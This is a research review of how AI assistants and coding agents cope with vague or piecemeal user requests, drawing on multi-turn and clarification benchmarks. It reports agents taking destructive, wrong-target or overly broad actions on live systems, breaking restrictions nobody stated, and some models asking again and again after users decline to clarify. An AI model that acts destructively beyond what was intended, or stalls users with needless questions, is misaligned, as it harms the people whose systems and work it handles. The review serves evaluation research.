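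A persistent intent stays in force until the user revises or withdraws it. Ram and colleagues distinguish records that the user can only restore from ones the user can change. HistoryPalette lets the user restore earlier versions of an image but not edit the specification behind them. Stylette turns a request about how a web page should look into a list of specific style settings that the user can inspect and revise.

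None of these durations suits everything a user says. A host who mentions that a guest has coeliac disease expects the assistant to remember it for every dinner with that guest, who could fall ill if it forgets. But "somewhere quiet" may apply only to Friday. If the assistant keeps applying it, it will choose quiet restaurants for the next year, and the host may never work out why.

### Who shaped the intent

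An intent can come from the user, the system or both, regardless of who does most of the work. SketchGPT proposes an interpretation of a user's sketch and instructions, which the user then corrects. The software contributes much of the content, but the review counts the intent as the user's because the user had already decided the aim. With PrISM-Observer, the intent comes from the system. It tracks a routine task through a smartwatch and offers advice when the wearer skips a step or does one out of order, and the wearer can only accept or ignore it. The intent comes from both in agentAR, which builds a whole augmented-reality application from the user's spoken description and decides its structure, which the user never specified.

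Ram and colleagues also separate shaping an intent from taking the initiative. They say a system that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative without shaping the intent, while one that silently fills in a default shapes the intent without taking the initiative. The point about defaults is a useful warning. But a question can also shape intent, as when a host says "Italian" only because the assistant asked about cuisine.

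The review finds that systems for undecided users tend to share authorship of the aim by offering candidates, while systems for users with an unstated answer tend to leave the aim to the user. It concludes that designers should worry less about how much control each side has and more about what the user can supply at that moment. Earlier work was organised around control, including *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers. The advice seems right, but the finding supports it only weakly because the categories overlap by definition. A system that generates candidates for the user to choose from will nearly always count as one that steers the user through candidates.

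### What most of the designs have in common

Whichever kind of gap they address, most of the systems start by producing a draft, a set of options or a proposed interpretation for the user to react to. Language and image models have made this easy, but Ram and colleagues think designers use it too readily, including for people who already know what they want. For example, the host whose mother has asked for Thai food gains nothing from comparing three restaurants of different kinds.

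Most systems also stick to one mechanism. An assistant might do better to offer varied options at first, move to specific settings once the user has a direction, and ask for confirmation only when the user's aim is stable and its interpretation is in doubt. It would need a way to tell which stage the user has reached.

Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative wish from a firm decision, so "Maybe Thai?" and "it has to be Thai" lead to the same search. The user's tentativeness is separate from the system's uncertainty, because an assistant can identify the word "Thai" with high confidence while the host is only considering it. Ram and colleagues suggest showing a preview when the wish is tentative and acting when the decision is firm. They also suggest letting users mark parts of a request as provisional, which would be easy to build, though users may not bother.

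Few systems record who introduced an idea. One exception is CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design problems, where each item's fill shows whether the person or the AI wrote it. Without such a record, people may mistake a system's suggestion for their own.

There is good experimental evidence that people make this mistake. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short ideas for problems such as plastic in the oceans, then write a sentence about each idea. Everyone used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, the participants reread the sentences and said whether each idea and each sentence was their own work or had involved AI.

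When people had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, they identified the source of the idea correctly about 92% of the time. When the idea came from the chatbot but they had written the sentence, this fell to 38%, which is worse than chance. Mostly, they remembered the chatbot's idea as their own. They also credited AI with about 36% of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence. They were overconfident about how well they had done.

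The experiment didn't involve preferences, and the participants had little reason to care about the ideas afterwards, so a host might remember more clearly who first proposed the Georgian restaurant. But many of these tools encourage people to rewrite suggestions in their own words, and in the experiment, rewriting led to the worst memory of where an idea came from. Zindulka and colleagues did not test whether labels like those in CoExploreDS would help.

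### A review organised by process

Kim and colleagues had reviewed a smaller set of papers in a different way. They searched for work from December 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned both generative AI and intent in the title or abstract. They found 2,381 papers, of which 469 came from their chosen conferences and journals, and 127 of those seemed relevant from their abstracts. They read these in full, kept 45, and added one from another venue.

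They sorted the features of these systems by what the user is doing at the time:

- articulation, or making a vague wish specific
- exploration, or discovering new wishes
- management, or keeping track of wishes as they change
- synchronization, or checking how the output reflects them

Of the 46 papers, 16 described systems that let users point to part of an output to say what they wanted changed, and 14 described systems that broke a vague request into smaller parts. Only five described systems that let users go back to earlier intents to edit or reuse them, and two dealt with how several intents relate to each other. No system supported all four activities.

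Ram and colleagues object that features in the same group can solve different problems. Breaking a request into parts may remind one user of a forgotten requirement but give another a list of things they don't care about. Ram and colleagues' scheme is more useful for deciding how to handle a particular gap. The process view is better for finding problems in a long session, when the user has stated a dozen requirements and wants to know which still apply.

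Kim and colleagues also built a writing tool, IntentFlow, that supports all four activities. It lists the intents it finds in a request, provides sliders and tags for adjusting them, lets the user pin the ones to keep, and highlights the passages that reflect each one. Twelve people each wrote one text with it and another with an ordinary chat interface. They had to restate a requirement an average of 4.3 times with chat because the system had got it wrong, compared with 0.5 times with IntentFlow. They also reported less effort and frustration with it. One participant complained that the chat interface changed the whole text when asked to change a specific part.

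The difference in corrections is large, but the counting method probably exaggerates it. Participants labelled their own typed messages as corrections, adjustments and so on, but the software labelled every slider movement as an adjustment. Moving a slider to fix a misunderstanding therefore would not have counted as a correction. IntentFlow also differed from the chat interface in so many ways that a designer can't tell from the comparison which feature to copy.

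### From prototypes to products

The larger review has no such comparison. Ram and colleagues did not collect results on whether people using the 198 systems got what they wanted, how long it took or how many mistakes they missed. Their advice to offer candidates to undecided users and confirmations to decided ones is therefore a reasoned hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people several mechanisms and vary how much those people had decided beforehand. Researchers have run experiments on some individual tools, such as DirectGPT, which lets users click on what they want to change.

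The review also can't show how common the mechanisms are in products, though some products do use them. *Prompting Generative AI with Interaction-Augmented Instructions* (2025) lists the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's Canvas alongside research tools, because both let users select a piece of text for the AI to work on. *Interaction Methods in Generative AI Image Tools* (Park, Luckow and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 research systems with nine commercial ones. Text prompts were the main form of input overall, but the commercial tools concentrated on numerical and other parameters, while the research tools made more use of meaningful attributes and visual arrangement.

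Incentives partly explain the difference. Researchers publish new interfaces, and a plain follow-up question in a chat window is not new, so it could be the most common mechanism in daily use and still appear in very few of the 198 papers.

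## Simulated conversations: requests revealed a piece at a time

To test how well models cope when users supply details one by one, researchers need many conversations about the same task. Collecting these from people is slow, so researchers often use a simulated user, which is a language model or script that plays the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It took tasks that models did well from one complete instruction and measured what happened when the same information arrived over several messages.

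### Splitting an instruction

Laban and colleagues prepared about 600 instructions from existing tests. A language model split each one into pieces, called shards, and reworded every piece as something a person might type. The first piece gives the general aim. Each of the others adds one detail, and they make sense in any order. To check the rewording, the researchers gave models all the pieces in a single list. If models scored less than 80% as well on the list as on the original, the rewording had probably lost something, so the researchers dropped the instruction. They reviewed the rest by hand.

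One of the originals is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Melting removes 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. The first piece of the split version is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four pieces are that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 in total, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

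The simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, has all five pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation. If the model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user gives the rate. The model may ask a question, discuss the problem or answer, and it isn't told that more details are coming. If it knows the rate and the target and answers 3 hours, that answer follows from what it knows but is wrong, so the conversation continues and the simulated user mentions the melting next. The conversation ends when the model gives the right answer or the pieces run out. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues point out that only the best answer counts. A model therefore gets up to five tries at this problem, but only one when it receives the whole instruction at once.

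The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

### How much the models lost

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Laban and colleagues describe the fall as one from about 90% to 65%. Those round figures fit the four tasks that have a right answer better than captions and summaries, where even the best models scored low to begin with. Averaged over all models and tasks, the loss was 39% of the original score. GPT-4.1 was fairly typical, with these scores out of 100:

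| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Putting all the pieces in one message tests whether the rewording itself lowers scores. Across the 15 models, this preserved 95% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. Translation was an exception to the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Earlier translations stay correct when a new sentence arrives, whereas the detail about melting snow changes the entire answer to Jay's problem.

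Running each instruction ten times also shows whether a model fails consistently or erratically. A model that averages 60% on ten problems might solve the same six every time, or it might solve each of the ten in six runs out of ten. To distinguish these cases, Laban and colleagues define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over an instruction's runs, which is roughly how well a good run goes, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The first model has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the second has 100 for both.

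Real models moved towards the erratic pattern. When instructions came in pieces, average aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. These measures exaggerate the contrast between the two changes, because when answers are either right or wrong, a model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has the same aptitude as one that solves it every time. A model can therefore get much worse at a problem without any recorded loss of aptitude. Even so, many of the failed conversations could have succeeded on another try.

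Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left an unreliability of about 30 points. Even at zero, today's language models don't always give the same reply to the same input, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Why an early mistake sticks

Laban and colleagues think the problem starts when a model answers too soon. If a user asks only when Jay will be ready, the model might assume that he needs 100 snowballs and work out a time. That assumption is then part of the conversation, alongside what the user typed. When the user mentions that the target is 60, the model may adjust its earlier calculation instead of starting again, and keep some of the details it made up.

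The transcripts fit this account. In the maths and Python tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as models revised them. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest message, but only 8% to documents from the second or third.

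These are correlations, and models may answer early on problems that are hard for other reasons. Two further conditions give more direct evidence. On the four tasks with right answers, GPT-4o scored 59 when it received one piece per message. It scored 65 when every message repeated all the earlier pieces, and 77 when a final message rejected the earlier answers and listed every piece again. Given the same list in a new conversation, it scored 91. The model had all the information in both of the last two cases, so the earlier conversation itself seems to have lowered its score.

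Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of this was due to the model's own replies. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The results suggest that earlier replies do hurt some answers, but that removing all of them is a poor general remedy. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. It rose by 22 points for tool calls but fell by 13 for code, presumably because an early draft of a program contains useful work as well as wrong guesses.

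The two reasoning models in the original test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. They also wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions. Telling models in advance that details might arrive over several turns improved scores by about 1%.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since retested models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average loss was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python.

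Li and colleagues ran the six tasks again in 2026. When the instructions came a piece at a time, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original test, so figures from the two tests aren't comparable, but within the 2026 test both newer models lost less than GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than Luna, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee coping well when its details arrive late.

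The effect also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions they answered using a search system. Splitting up the question made the searches worse. Spreading the pieces over several messages recovered part of the loss for some search methods, because the system could search again with each message. Without search, spreading out the pieces lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

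Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to hold off answering or ask when something was missing. The models then held off too often, so the researchers trained each one to match the final answers it gave when it received everything in one message. On maths, the models recovered 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. They didn't need to learn the solutions from a stronger model, which suggests that the original failure was mostly a habit rather than a lack of ability.

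So the effect was smaller in 2026 but had not gone away. Even stronger models have come out since these tests, so the loss may well have shrunk further.

### Misread intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that ability isn't the problem, but they attribute much of the failure to the exchange between user and model. They defend the model's early guess on the grounds that developers train models to be helpful and a typical user would rather see a provisional answer than answer a string of questions.

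The guess does harm because the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and just supplies the next piece. The model can then treat its answer as acceptable so far. In the terms of Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, the simulated user gives no negative evidence. A person told "3 hours" would be more likely to reply "no, some of them melt".

Liu and colleagues express the argument as a formula:

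P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. P(response | intent) represents how well the model carries out a task when the user's intent is given, and they argue that this stays high. P(intent | conversation) represents how well the model infers that intent from what the user has typed, and they attribute the loss to this term.

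Their remedy is to put a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It works in three steps:

1. A model called the Refiner compares a few failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks, and writes a short list of rules for rewriting requests.
2. The Mediator reads the current conversation and, following those rules, writes one complete request in the user's voice.
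3. The assistant answers that request.

They tested this on the four tasks with right answers, after putting the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 scored a little over 90 with complete instructions and 48.5 when the instructions came in pieces. Rewriting raised the lower score to 72.6. It also raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 60.8 to 81.9 and GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 73.9. For each model, rewriting recovered somewhat more than half of the loss. Reminding the model of earlier facts helped far less. For GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score to 54.7, and a memory system to 56.5.

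This is good evidence that the models could do the tasks, but weaker evidence for another of the paper's claims, that larger models and better training can't solve the problem because users leave out information the model needs. In this test, the user has given the model all the information it needs by the end. The Mediator works from the same conversation as the assistant, and one of its rules is to take facts from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies. That rule is sensible for any conversation and has little to do with a particular user's habits. Chen and colleagues also closed most of the gap through training alone.

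Liu and colleagues also did not try a simulated user who objects to wrong answers. That would be the obvious way to find out how much of the loss comes from the user's silence.

### Users who answer badly

Laban's simulated user at least answers clearly and truthfully. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested ten models with less helpful ones. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each with six types of user, producing 6,120 short dialogues. They sort ambiguity into five dimensions:

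- **Linguistic:** the words have several meanings, as in "Please tell me about the seal."
- **Intent:** the goal or scope is unclear, as in "Help me write a report."
- **Contextual:** a person, place or time is missing, as in a request for New York's weather forecast that gives no day.
- **Epistemic:** the request relies on knowledge or standards that the model may not share, as in "Recommend a good movie."
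- **Interactional:** the user's replies create the confusion, for example by calling something urgent and then saying there is no rush.

The six user personas are precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, and unwilling to answer. At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request. Luo and colleagues count answering as correct after the user gives a precise reply or refuses to reply, and asking as correct after the other four kinds of reply.

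They conclude that models tend to answer too early. The clearest evidence is from the opening turn, where every request is ambiguous and the model should always ask a clarifying question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered immediately in about 11% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 22%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 25% and a small Llama model in 47%. Some of these answers were probably fine. Claude immediately answered nearly three-quarters of the requests with unclear scope, but these include requests like "Tell me about quantum computing", and many people who ask that would be happy with an overview.

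Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy drops as the dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1 falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. But for all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within about a percentage point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy across personas. We would expect this if a dialogue counted as correct only when every decision so far was right. If so, much of the decline comes from the scoring rather than from models getting worse as they go.

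Some models had the opposite fault. When the user refused to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice only 14.5% of the time, which means it nearly always asked again. It also kept asking after about half of the precise replies. The small Qwen model was right after 97% of precise replies but only 37% of vague ones, because it tended to answer either way. Overall accuracy, which ranged from 58% to 77%, may not show either habit.

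The marking scheme is also debatable. If a user has given two vague replies, a reasonable guess that the user can react to may be more useful than a third question, but the test counts the guess as a mistake. The test doesn't measure whether asking led to a better result.

Luo and colleagues' own system, ClarifyAgent, tracks which details are missing or contradictory and guesses the user's persona before deciding whether to ask. It raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 71% to 88% and a small Qwen model's from 58% to 88%. It chooses from the same six personas used to generate the test, so it would probably improve accuracy less with real people, whose vagueness varies from one detail to the next.

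### Restating the request and starting afresh

Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new conversation when one goes wrong, and to begin it with the whole request in a single message. Users can ask the model in the old conversation to summarize everything they have said, then paste the summary into the new one. GPT-4o's scores support this advice, since it did much better when it received a full list of what the user had said in a new conversation than at the end of a failed one.

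The user should read the summary first, because it may include the model's assumptions. A host who has spent ten messages planning a dinner might find "Italian" in the summary, though they never asked for it. An interface could also write the summary automatically and let the user correct it, which would make Liu and colleagues' rewriting step a check on the model's understanding. In their version, the user doesn't see the rewrite, so a mistake in it would look like any other bad answer.

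Starting a new conversation works better for drafts and calculations than for actions. If an agent has already messaged five guests, starting over won't unsend those messages, and an agent that has lost the record of sending them might send them again.

### What a scripted user leaves out

Laban and colleagues believe that their test underestimates the problem, because their simulated user eventually states every requirement, never changes its mind and never gives up in frustration. Real users are less thorough. In an experiment the paper cites, people who had a complete question in front of them and had to ask a model about it through chat passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

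Other differences could make the losses smaller in real conversations. A person can say what is wrong with an answer, or notice that the model has missed the point and start again without being told to. Many people also give most of the important details at once. Laban and colleagues found large losses even when they split instructions into just two pieces, but they tested this on only 31 instructions, all more complicated than average. Nobody can tell from these simulations alone which differences matter more, particularly as language models playing users don't reply quite as people do.

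The biggest omission from Laban's test is users who haven't decided what they want. Every simulated conversation starts from a finished instruction with a known answer or a fixed standard for scoring, so all the missing details are underexpressed rather than indeterminate, in Ram and colleagues' terms. An early draft can then help only if it happens to be right. But a wrong suggestion can be useful to a host who has no cuisine in mind, because they find out what they want by turning down the steakhouse. The advice to state everything in one message doesn't help that host until they know what they want.

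## Simulated clients: whether agents ask before they act

The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' test eventually reveals every detail, whether or not the model asks, and a wrong answer does no lasting harm. If a model tells Jay that he will be ready in 3 hours, he can object before the snowball fight starts. But an agent may delete a file or charge a customer before the user has a chance to object. If it guessed wrong, its later steps build on the mistake, and the user may have to inspect a computer system or a bank statement to find it.

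An agent therefore needs to be more confident before it acts. If a wrong booking in the dinner example lost 80 instead of 8, the agent would need to be 98.75% confident to skip the question, up from 87.5%.

To find out whether agents ask, researchers start with a task that has complete requirements and an automatic way to check the result. They remove one requirement from the request and usually give that requirement to a simulated client, which reveals it only if the agent asks about it. Then they score the agent's work against the complete requirements, including the one they removed.

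### Guessing on a live system

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which has no client and tests whether an agent will stop instead of guessing. Its 69 families of tasks come from the routine work of running software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, restarting a test server or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented accident (such as GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017), a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

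Every task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in three ways:

- **Intent clarity**, in four levels, from a fully stated action to a request with little context and hints that the system is in live use.
- **Target certainty**, in four levels, from the exact name of the thing to change to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several things.
- **Potential damage**, in two levels, from a contained system to a shared or live one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone.

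That makes 2,208 requests. The computer system, the tools and the correct action stay the same across the 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. After each run, a script compares the system with its earlier state and records whether the agent did what the user intended, changed the wrong thing, or did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and passes it messages. The figures are percentages of all runs:

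| Harness and model | Intended action only | Wrong target | Too broad | Either mistake | Asked instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
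| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

So agents made at least one of the two mistakes in 27% to 46% of runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, but only for runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most successes and the most mistakes, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, as requests went from naming the target exactly to describing it most vaguely, the share with only the intended action fell from 68% to 9%, and actions on the wrong target rose from 10% to 75%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, reducing the share with only the intended action from 51% to 29%. An agent can often work out what to do with a named branch, but it can't tell which of four old branches the user meant.

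Cues about potential damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Their actions were no more careful on shared or live systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked slightly more often, in 47% of runs instead of 42%, but under the theory the increase should be much larger when a mistake can't be undone.

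This result is troubling, but only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both cases. The models are also fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may respond more to the danger.

A clarifying question might not have prevented all the overly broad actions, because agents went too far in 31% of the runs with an action even when the request named the target exactly. They did worst on tasks that involve shared settings, such as traffic routing or server capacity, where a change meant for one service can affect others. Agents went too far in 60% of all runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14% to 38% on other tasks. All the agents ran with confirmation switched off, so these figures don't predict how often accidents happen when a person approves each step.

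### Missing goals and missing rules

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and distinguished finishing a task from obeying its rules. They took 48 tasks, removed one kind of information at a time or made it vague, and ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of tasks and almost always obeyed the rules. When the request left out the goal, they finished only 14%. When it left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, they finished 77.5% but broke the unstated restriction in every task they finished.

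The comparison reveals a weakness in relying on agents to ask, though it may seem unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. An agent that hasn't been told the goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a prohibition can carry on as if nothing were missing. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated how much success would have risen if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions. The increase was 24 percentage points for missing goals but only 3 for missing restrictions, because agents seldom asked about restrictions. It is therefore safer for users to state prohibitions at the start.

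The harness also affects how often an agent asks, so a designer can change this without changing the model. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option. They still regard the tendency to ask as mainly a property of the model, whereas Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses than between models. Most of that variation came from one harness, NullClaw, in which agents asked in 27% of runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the others.

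### How much a client's answers help

The benchmark *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents gain when someone does answer their questions. Its 100 projects are based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it starts writing the software.

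The researchers then copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the project counts as a success only if it passes every test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants (512 in total, about five per project), with half marks for incomplete answers. The runs are separate so that the questions don't reveal requirements the agent missed.

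| Model | Projects that passed every test (%) | Clarification score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 |

Two of the models also attempted the projects in two other conditions, one without a client and one with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of projects without a client, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed somewhat more than half of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements.

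This is strong evidence that answers help, though the scores without a client probably make the need for them look greater than it usually is. The tests require particular input and output formats, so an agent that doesn't know them can fail even if its software is sensible. SWE-Clar also doesn't show whether agents would choose to ask, because their instructions tell them to.

Even so, the agents stopped asking early, when the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the rest from the files. They also misunderstood some of what the client told them, and 3% to 6% of their answers about fully explained requirements were wrong.

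Agents also sometimes understood a request correctly but wrote software that didn't match that understanding. In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed data should produce an error and an empty history should not. But its program converted the data to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history. A client who read the agent's summary would have had no reason to expect the bug.

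### Early and late answers

In SWE-Clar, agents did much worse when they could alternate between asking questions and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of projects instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 13% instead of 39%. Their clarification scores also fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements, which resembles what happened to Laban and colleagues' models after an early wrong answer. The test covered only two of the weaker models, but the difference is large enough to recommend a separate round of questions before a long job.

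*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* isolates the effect of timing by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they ask. On short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time, compared with 80% for agents with complete instructions and 40% for agents that never learned the goal. The benefit was small by the halfway point and gone by 70% of the way through. Information about which data to use lost value more gradually. The success rate fell from 46% to 36% when that information was delayed until the halfway point, compared with 33% when it was never given.

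The paper's abstract goes further, stating that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but the paper's results don't support that as a general rule. In code repair, agents that learned the goal nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. A late answer is often better than none, though more of the earlier work may be wasted.

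By default, the models in that study asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of its 100 sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, with the first coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Asking about the right thing

An agent can ask many questions without asking about what is missing from the request. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests for this with 750 programming problems. It makes three ambiguous versions of each by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The simulated user is a script that gives a fixed reply when the agent asks about a listed topic.

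The eleven agents covered between 77% and 87% of the key questions in their first message. They differed much more over a whole conversation, recovering between 39% and 95% of the missing conditions. Vague terms such as "clean up" caused the most trouble, presumably because an agent can read them without noticing that information is missing.

ClarEval also counts how many turns an agent takes to clarify a condition, but it leaves out conditions the agent never clarifies, so an agent that asks one easy question and gives up can look efficient. The paper's combined score corrects for this. A larger problem is that every request in ClarEval is ambiguous, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would also ask about clear requests. *CLEAT* (2026) avoids this by testing complete instructions as well. It reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and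 chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time overall.

Neither measure shows whether the answer would improve the result. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, address this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and optimisation software calculates how much each fact matters. For a given fact, it computes:

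Δ = min over plans [ max( loss without the fact, loss with the fact ) ]

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. An agent that hasn't asked has to choose a plan without knowing whether the fact holds. Δ is the loss from the safest plan if the worse possibility turns out to be true. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask. Unlike the earlier value-of-information formula, Δ doesn't require estimating how likely each possibility is.

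In one task, the agent chooses a recipe for sweets. A new price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so Δ is 0. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

Many important facts have a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't affect the best plan. In a task about shared rides, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 but not that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything learns both facts, but one that thinks through its plan should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

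When the agents received every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model. When they had to ask, the results were much worse:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Important facts learned | Twins learned | Final plan impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
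| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

The three models that asked regularly learned the important facts only slightly more often than they learned the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there, but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

Some of the difficulty comes from an artificial rule that the operator answers only questions about specific things. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might well mention vehicle 1. The rule stops agents from collecting every fact with a single question, but it also penalises a sensible way to begin. It doesn't explain as well why agents fail to prefer important facts over twins, because it applies equally to both.

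It can be hard to tell in advance which facts matter. Vehicle 1's deadline has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. The Δ for a 25-minute limit on rides instead rises from 0 to 0.141 when the agent knows all the other facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents could use the optimisation software to rank possible questions.

Agents can also learn to choose better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports, rewarding questions that were new, specific to the report, likely to help and possible for the user to answer. A separate coding agent fixed 22% of bugs without any questions, 36% with answers to an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 37% with answers to an average of 3.0 questions from the small model. When they removed the reward for answerable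 questions, success fell to 24%, hardly better than not asking. A user can send a screenshot or an error message, but usually can't explain what happened inside the program.

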